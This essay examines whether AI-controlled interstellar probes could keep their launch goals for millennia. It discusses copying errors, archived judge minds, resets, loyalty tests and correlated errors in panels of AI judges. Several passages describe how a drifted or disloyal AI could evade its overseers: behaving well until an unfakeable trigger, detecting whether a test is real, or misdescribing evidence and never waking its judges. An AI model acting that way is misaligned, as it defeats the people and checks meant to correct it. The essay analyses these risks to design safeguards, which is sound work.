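Makers could instead reduce the number of generations between themselves and the last probe. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, shows why this matters, using hardware as the example. Machines cut, weld and measure with limited accuracy, so each generation of probes may build a slightly worse one. In this toy model the quality of the nth generation is S(n) = qⁿ, and the time it needs to copy itself is

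T(n) = 425/(S(n) − 0.1) years.

If quality falls 5% with each copying (q = 0.95), copying gets slower and stops after 45 generations. With stars 5 light-years apart, the fleet never gets beyond 225 light-years. It takes 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light-years and another 114,000 to cover the next 100, even though its software has not changed.

In the model, every generation is worse than the last, which overstates the danger. Living cells have the same problem, but their error rate settles at a stable level if copying is accurate enough. Kowald argues, however, that makers would have little reason to build in that accuracy, because extra checks slow down each copy and people want results within their own lifetimes. The same impatience could lead them to include too few checks of the goal.

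In *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a civilisation launches probes directly at distant targets instead of hopping from star to star, and could reach nearly every star in a galaxy within two or three generations of probes. If each generation had a 1% chance of corrupting the goal (again an invented number), the goal would have a 97% chance of being intact after three generations. A fleet that crossed 1,000 light-years in hops of 5 would need 200 generations, which would reduce the chance to 13%. Robin Hanson had predicted that spreading civilisations would evolve towards rapid expansion at the expense of everything else. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that this would take many generations of colonies, and direct launches need only a few.

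The main objection is that heavier probes take more energy to launch. For their most ambitious case, sending probes to every galaxy within reach, Armstrong and Sandberg propose dismantling Mercury and turning it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. If the self-copying part of each probe weighed 30 grams, six hours of the swarm's power would be enough for all the launches. If it weighed 500 tons, the launches would take between about 750 and 11,400 years.

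Dust is another weak point, because at 99% of the speed of light a collision with a tiny grain could destroy a probe. They therefore allow 40 probes for each galaxy, rounded up from about 31. The number required grows exponentially with dust density, so ten times as much dangerous dust would raise it from 31 to about 700 trillion. Trips within our own galaxy could be slower, which would make each grain less dangerous, but space there contains more dust.

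Direct launches also mean fewer successive copies, but the journey is no shorter. A probe crossing 1,000 light-years at a tenth of the speed of light takes 10,000 years, and its memory can decay during that time. A probe that came by shorter hops would inherit its predecessors' experience of many other systems. One launched directly arrives with its makers' original design, so the makers would gain fidelity partly by giving up chances to learn.

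### The cost of carrying the goal

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote Forethought's work on lock-in with two others, argues that faithful probes would hardly be slower than probes that care only about spreading, so they would not always lose the race to them. He compares a civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy lives with one that wants only to expand. Both need probes that carry an AI, star charts and a huge store of engineering knowledge. Instructions about what to do with the stars afterwards might add a billionth to that store and slow the probe by a trillionth. When the pure expanders had travelled ten billion light-years, the others would be a hundredth of a light-year behind.

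The premise that storage requires little material looks sound. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the AI and all its blueprints would need no more than a few grams of a very dense storage material. Shulman adds that the happier civilisation could first expand at nearly full speed and turn to its real goal only when there was nothing left to reach.

Shulman's figure covers storing the values but not keeping probes faithful to them. In Kowald's model, a probe takes about 500 years to reach the next star and at first another 500 to copy itself. Spending one extra year testing each new controller's goal would slow the fleet by 0.1%, a billion times Shulman's figure. Rejecting redesigns would add to the delay, since some of them would have made the probes faster.

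Postponing the goal also means that the instructions about happy lives have no effect on what any probe does while the fleet is expanding, and the controllers learn only about travelling and copying. Until the expansion ended, a controller that had lost the goal would behave exactly like one that had kept it, so testing its ordinary work would not reveal the loss.

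## Could several minds keep one another faithful for millennia?

A controller whose goal has drifted may be unable to notice, but another mind on board that still has the launch goal might. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* uses this idea to make the strongest case for very long stability. It argues that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create an AI-run institution with a fixed goal, such as a world government, and let it defend itself, the institution could keep pursuing that goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

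This is a claim about what is possible, and it requires that somebody first build AIs that match people at every relevant task and learn how to give them an intended goal. The institution must also have no serious rivals, so that it can use slow and wasteful safeguards.

Forethought is most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, because an institution there could halt all technical and social change and would then rarely face a dilemma its founders hadn't considered. A survey probe can't avoid unfamiliar situations this way, since its job is to look for things nobody has seen. Forethought knows of no credible objection to complete stability, but admits that it can't rule out every source of drift.

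### Why goals drift

Human goals change with age, bodily needs such as hunger, social pressure, and new information and arguments. Forethought suggests these tendencies helped our ancestors reproduce. People pursue goals that usually lead to reproduction rather than reproduction itself, and the most useful of these goals depend on a person's age and circumstances. If developers understood how training forms an AI's goals, they could remove many of these causes of change.

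Current AI agents are not very well protected against goal drift. The AI fund managers that Arike and colleagues tested drifted after reading emails from unhappy stakeholders, which looks much like social pressure.

Even a well-designed AI has to learn, and learning could shift its goal or the concepts used to state it. Forethought thinks such drift could be extremely rare, but it designs the institution to stay faithful even if some members don't.

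### Resets, supervisors and archived judges

The institution gives the least power to the minds that have been learning and acting the longest. Minds whose work needs little background are often reset to a well-tested earlier state. Those that need long experience have supervisors who know less about the work but can block a disastrous action. On a probe, the program that looks after the pumps could reset every month and reread its manual. A controller that had spent 3,000 years on a theory of life could not reset without losing that work, but a fresher copy could review each landing it proposed.

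The final authority is an archived mind. Before launch, the makers could spend years discussing difficult cases with an AI until it understood what they meant by "harm", then store it. When a doubtful case arose, the probe would start a fresh copy, ask it for a ruling and shut the copy down. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

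A fresh judge still has to learn about the case, and this could change its values. Forethought suggests three signs of trouble:

- The informed judge's wishes plainly contradict the original goal.
- A less informed copy, given an accurate summary of the judge's reasoning, is sure that it breaks a rule the copy never wanted broken.
- The ruling depends on something that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which the judge heard the arguments.

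Several copies can test for the third sign by hearing the same case in different orders. If they can't agree, the institution picks a safe option, though perhaps not the best one, and may avoid the subject from then on.

The minds also test one another's loyalty. They can simulate a crisis and watch how another mind behaves, or inspect its internal activity for signs that it is trying to work out whether the crisis is real. With good enough tools, they could directly change whether it believes it is being tested. The information that corrupted a mind might also corrupt its examiners, so Forethought would let a few unaffected examiners raise the alarm and have everyone involved reset.

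A disloyal mind could behave well until it saw a signal that was easy to recognise but hard for its examiners to fake. Forethought's example is the factorisation of a very large number, which a mind can check quickly but its examiners can't produce. For a probe, a real alien ocean might be such a signal, because the examiners could not simulate one in convincing detail. Forethought would supervise a mind whenever it met something the examiners knew they could not test.

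### What a single probe lacks

Storing many minds would be easy, since error correction can preserve them like any other data. Running them takes computing power, but a probe often has time to run them one after another. If one judge needed a month to consider the brown film on the icy moon, nine judges could take turns on the same computer and finish in nine months, long before the ice closed in 60 years. The probe could not consult them during a failed braking burn, and it could probably run far fewer loyalty tests than a world government.

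A more serious problem is that the probe's controller also controls the judges. It maintains the computers they run on and writes the reports they read, whereas in Forethought's institution loyal minds far outnumber any that go wrong. If the controller's goals had drifted, it could describe the film as a mineral stain or never wake a judge at all. A small, fixed program could wake a judge before every irreversible action and supply the original sensor readings, but the controller would have to move that program to new hardware many times.

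The judges would also have no outsiders to compare themselves with. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes spacecraft that would carry an AI and tiny robots, which would build a radio telescope on arrival to receive further instructions. Earth could regularly broadcast its rulings on invented cases for the judges to compare with their own. They would not have to wait 80 years for a reply, although each ruling would be 40 years old when it reached the film's star. But people would have to keep transmitting for thousands of years, and if the two sets of rulings began to differ, the judges could not easily tell whether the probe or Earth had changed.

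A backup with the same design as the main unit can fail at almost the same moment. The first Ariane 5 rocket had two units for measuring its position and movement, with identical hardware and software. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence on 4 June 1996, both shut down almost together, and the rocket veered off course and exploded. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the software failed to convert a number from one format to another. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, whose flight path was different, and the routine that failed had no use after lift-off. The second unit was there in case the first one broke, but neither had broken when they shut down, because both were programmed to stop when they detected an error.

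### Nine judges who make the same mistake

Suppose nine judges each rule wrongly in 5% of cases and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, at least five of them will be wrong in only about one case in 30,000. If they always err together, the majority will be wrong in one case in 20, the same as a single judge.

Even a small shared weakness removes most of the benefit. Suppose all nine misjudge the same 1% of cases, and their other errors are independent:

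| How the judges err | Chance of a wrong majority | Expected wrong rulings in 10,000 cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 1 in 30,000 | 0.3 |
| All wrong on the same 1% of cases, otherwise independently | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| Always together | 1 in 20 | 500 |

Each judge is as accurate in the second row as in the first, but the panel makes about 300 times as many mistakes. Expanding the panel to a hundred judges with the same weakness would not help.

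Present AI models share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer counted as right if it was the most common one among 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

effective votes = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and r = 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more similar judges could not raise it above 1/r, or about 2.6.

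The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. If the models had been equally accurate individually but made independent errors, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

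Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, so a "wrong" answer was sometimes only unpopular. But the archived judges would have a similar task, predicting what their makers would have said about a doubtful case.

More capable judges may be less independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, all from different companies, each chose correctly 91–93% of the time. But they made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance, and by the formula above the three counted as only 1.4 independent judges. In another test, the errors of two models that differed only in their random training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. Copies of one archived mind, woken with different summaries of a case, would probably be at least as alike as those two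 models.

Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On a set of safety questions, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the six leading models alone. But on the other set, the three models from different companies beat the mixed panel, 93.3% to 91.5%. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number of judges doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

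The makers could therefore send several kinds of mind, each trained separately on different material. Before launch, they could test how often the minds make the same errors on cases with agreed answers, but this would not reveal a weakness that appeared only when the minds encountered alien chemistry. Each additional design would also add a risk that a mind had learned the wrong goal.

Different minds would still depend on the same instruments. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that real jurors vote on the evidence presented in court, without having seen the crime. A larger jury can therefore judge that evidence better but can't correct it if it is misleading. If the probe's only chemical sensor failed to detect that the film was copying itself, a thousand minds that judged the evidence perfectly could still approve destroying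 the film.

The probe could require all nine judges to approve an irreversible action. If each judge erred independently 5% of the time, they would almost never all approve a harmful action. But at least one would wrongly object to a harmless action 37% of the time, and the probe might then have to give up a repair it needed. Requiring unanimity also wouldn't catch mistakes that all the judges make. In Kohli's test, the nine models gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong.

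### The judge who has learned nothing

Suppose the probe finds the film 5,000 years after launch. When the archived judge is activated, it has only the scientific knowledge of its makers' time. The controller's case for taking a sample depends on a theory of chemistry that it developed over 2,000 years, and that theory no longer treats "alive" and "dead" as basic categories.

The judge stays faithful by not learning, so it may not understand what it has to decide. If it reads only a one-page summary, its values will almost certainly stay as they were, but its ruling may depend on whether the film is called "a self-copying coating" or "an organism without cells". If it spends ten years studying the new theory, it can understand the question, but it will have gone through much of the learning that might have changed the controller.

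Tomasik's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* raises the same difficulty about keeping a human in charge of very advanced AIs. Voters already struggle to judge complicated policies, and a human might be unable to form a sensible opinion about the plans of machines that knew vastly more. Formation Research notes that restarting an AI returns it to goals that no longer fit the state of the world. It sees this as a way to end a harmful AI's control, but on a probe it would be a drawback.

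Forethought's less informed copies offer a partial solution. One judge could learn the new chemistry and explain the case to a second, which would learn a little less and explain it to a third, and so on down to a judge that had learned nothing. Each judge would know only slightly more than the next, so each explanation would be easier to follow. But a series of small, acceptable changes could still add up to a large one. To detect this, the last judge would have to question the first directly, and it might not understand the answers.

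The panel is most useful when a ruling needs little new knowledge. An archived judge could easily see, without a new theory of life, that the controller had stopped sterilising its drills or had begun landing after two clean samples instead of twenty. Present agents acquire this kind of gradual lapse from their own records.

### The case against very long stability

The economist Robin Hanson argues that human values have drifted throughout history in something like a random walk, with no visible limit to how far they can go, and he expects them to drift faster as society changes faster. In a passage Tomasik quotes, Hanson grants that AIs might drift much less if their values were held in small, redundantly stored parts, insulated from everything else. But competition would still change which values had influence, even if no individual AI changed its own values.

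That distinction helps a lone probe, which has no rivals to displace it, but not a fleet, whose probes would compete with one another. Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, adds that even a power that ruled Earth would face competition from expanding aliens in roughly a billion years. This matters for claims about trillions of years but hardly affects a 10,000-year mission.

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky raises a similar worry about his own argument that this century might be the most important in history. He had based that argument partly on the idea that advanced AI could let societies fix their main features in place for billions of years. He calls this part underdeveloped and says he is "far from confident" in it. Technology could remove several causes of change, such as the deaths of rulers and the replacement of one generation by the next, but societies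 might still attack one another. Karnofsky replies that such attacks could also end if one power became dominant, if the powers divided up the galaxy by agreement, or if settlements in space proved easier to defend than to attack.

A probe would have no dying rulers or new generations of citizens, but it would lack the resources a rich society could use to protect itself from natural events. It would also keep looking for discoveries that might unsettle its concepts.

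There is also a general argument that values should eventually become stable. According to Karnofsky, a society may need only a few years to fix its values permanently, but to keep them open it must go on avoiding that choice. Tomasik compares this to a golf ball that rolls around at random until it drops into a hole and stays there. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes how stability could also increase over time, since a government that was secure for ten years could use them to secure the next twenty, then the next forty.

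This argument is a reason to expect drift to stop, but not necessarily at the launch goal. A controller that drifted for 500 years and then learned to protect its values would protect the wrong ones. A probe's safeguards therefore have to work from the first day.

Another objection is that survival requires values to change. If conditions keep changing, an agent with precise and permanent values may eventually face a situation in which keeping those values would be fatal. The agents that remain will be those whose values changed, perhaps until they valued little except survival.

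The usual reply is that agents can change their methods without changing their goals. A probe that wants to complete its survey already has a reason to stay alive, and can learn any technique that helps. This covers most emergencies, but some goals forbid the only method that works. If the survey probe could get the metal for a vital repair only by mining a living ocean, and its goals forbade that, a faithful controller would let the probe die. That would end a single-probe mission, but in a fleet, the probes that mined anyway would be the ones left to reproduce.

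Tomasik leans towards thinking that preserving goals is "pretty hard". Tomasik grants that rational agents have a strong motive to protect their goals, and that software, unlike a human brain, can be copied exactly. But a future society of AIs might have no single goal to protect, and software is much easier to alter than brains, which evolve slowly. Tomasik also doubts that a learning system could prove its own improvements safe, and suspects that the systems best suited to such proofs are the least able to keep learning.

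Some of these doubts concern whole civilisations and apply less to a probe, which can leave with one written goal and no competitors. The doubts about learning and self-improvement still apply in full, and a panel of judges reduces them only to the extent that its members fail in different ways. Over 10,000 years, a panel could plausibly prevent much of the drift that affects one mind at random, but there is much less reason to trust it if a discovery misleads every mind on board.

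### Would faithfulness be a good thing?

Tomasik observes that medieval European peasants might have been horrified by modern religious indifference and equality between the sexes. If they had launched a faithful probe, it would still be promoting their values today. People who build probes now might be wrong about something just as important, such as which creatures can suffer.

*AGI and Lock-in* accepts that locking in bad values could be a catastrophe for humanity's whole future. But some stability may be necessary to protect good values, including basic human rights, from people who would replace them with worse ones. Forethought suggests an institution that resists all changes except those from sources its founders endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A probe could not hold an election on Earth, but the goal it is launched with could include an instruction to keep thinking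 about what deserves protection.

This would make it harder to recognise drift. Suppose the controller concludes after a thousand years of reflection that microbes don't matter and it may land wherever it likes. It might have corrected its makers' mistake or found an excuse. Forethought's test is to ask a less informed copy whether the new view breaks a rule it never wanted broken, and the copy would say yes. But that answer wouldn't settle which had happened, because a medieval judge would have said the same about much of what we now consider moral progress.

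*Persistent Path-Dependence* suggests that progress may depend on new minds growing up without too much pressure to share the old views. It cites Max Planck's idea that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better theories replace them. An archived judge never dies, and a controller that designs its successors to agree with it keeps them from bringing new views.

Forethought also considers the possibility that careful moral thought leads all minds to similar conclusions, whatever values they start with. In that case, an institution could keep a mistaken goal only by refusing to pursue certain kinds of philosophy. A probe's makers would then have to choose between a controller that stayed faithful by avoiding such philosophy and one that might rightly abandon its mission.

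The safeguards also raise a moral question. Forethought notes that it would be seriously wrong to repeatedly reset human minds or put them through some of these tests, and that AIs might also have interests that matter. A probe's makers might plan to wake the same judge thousands of times, each time showing it a simulated disaster and then erasing it.

The harm a faithful probe could do depends on its mission. A lone Explorer with a mistaken goal might ruin a few sites. A Founder would raise children by the morality of people dead for thousands of years, and its judges would overrule any controller that tried to teach the children a better one.
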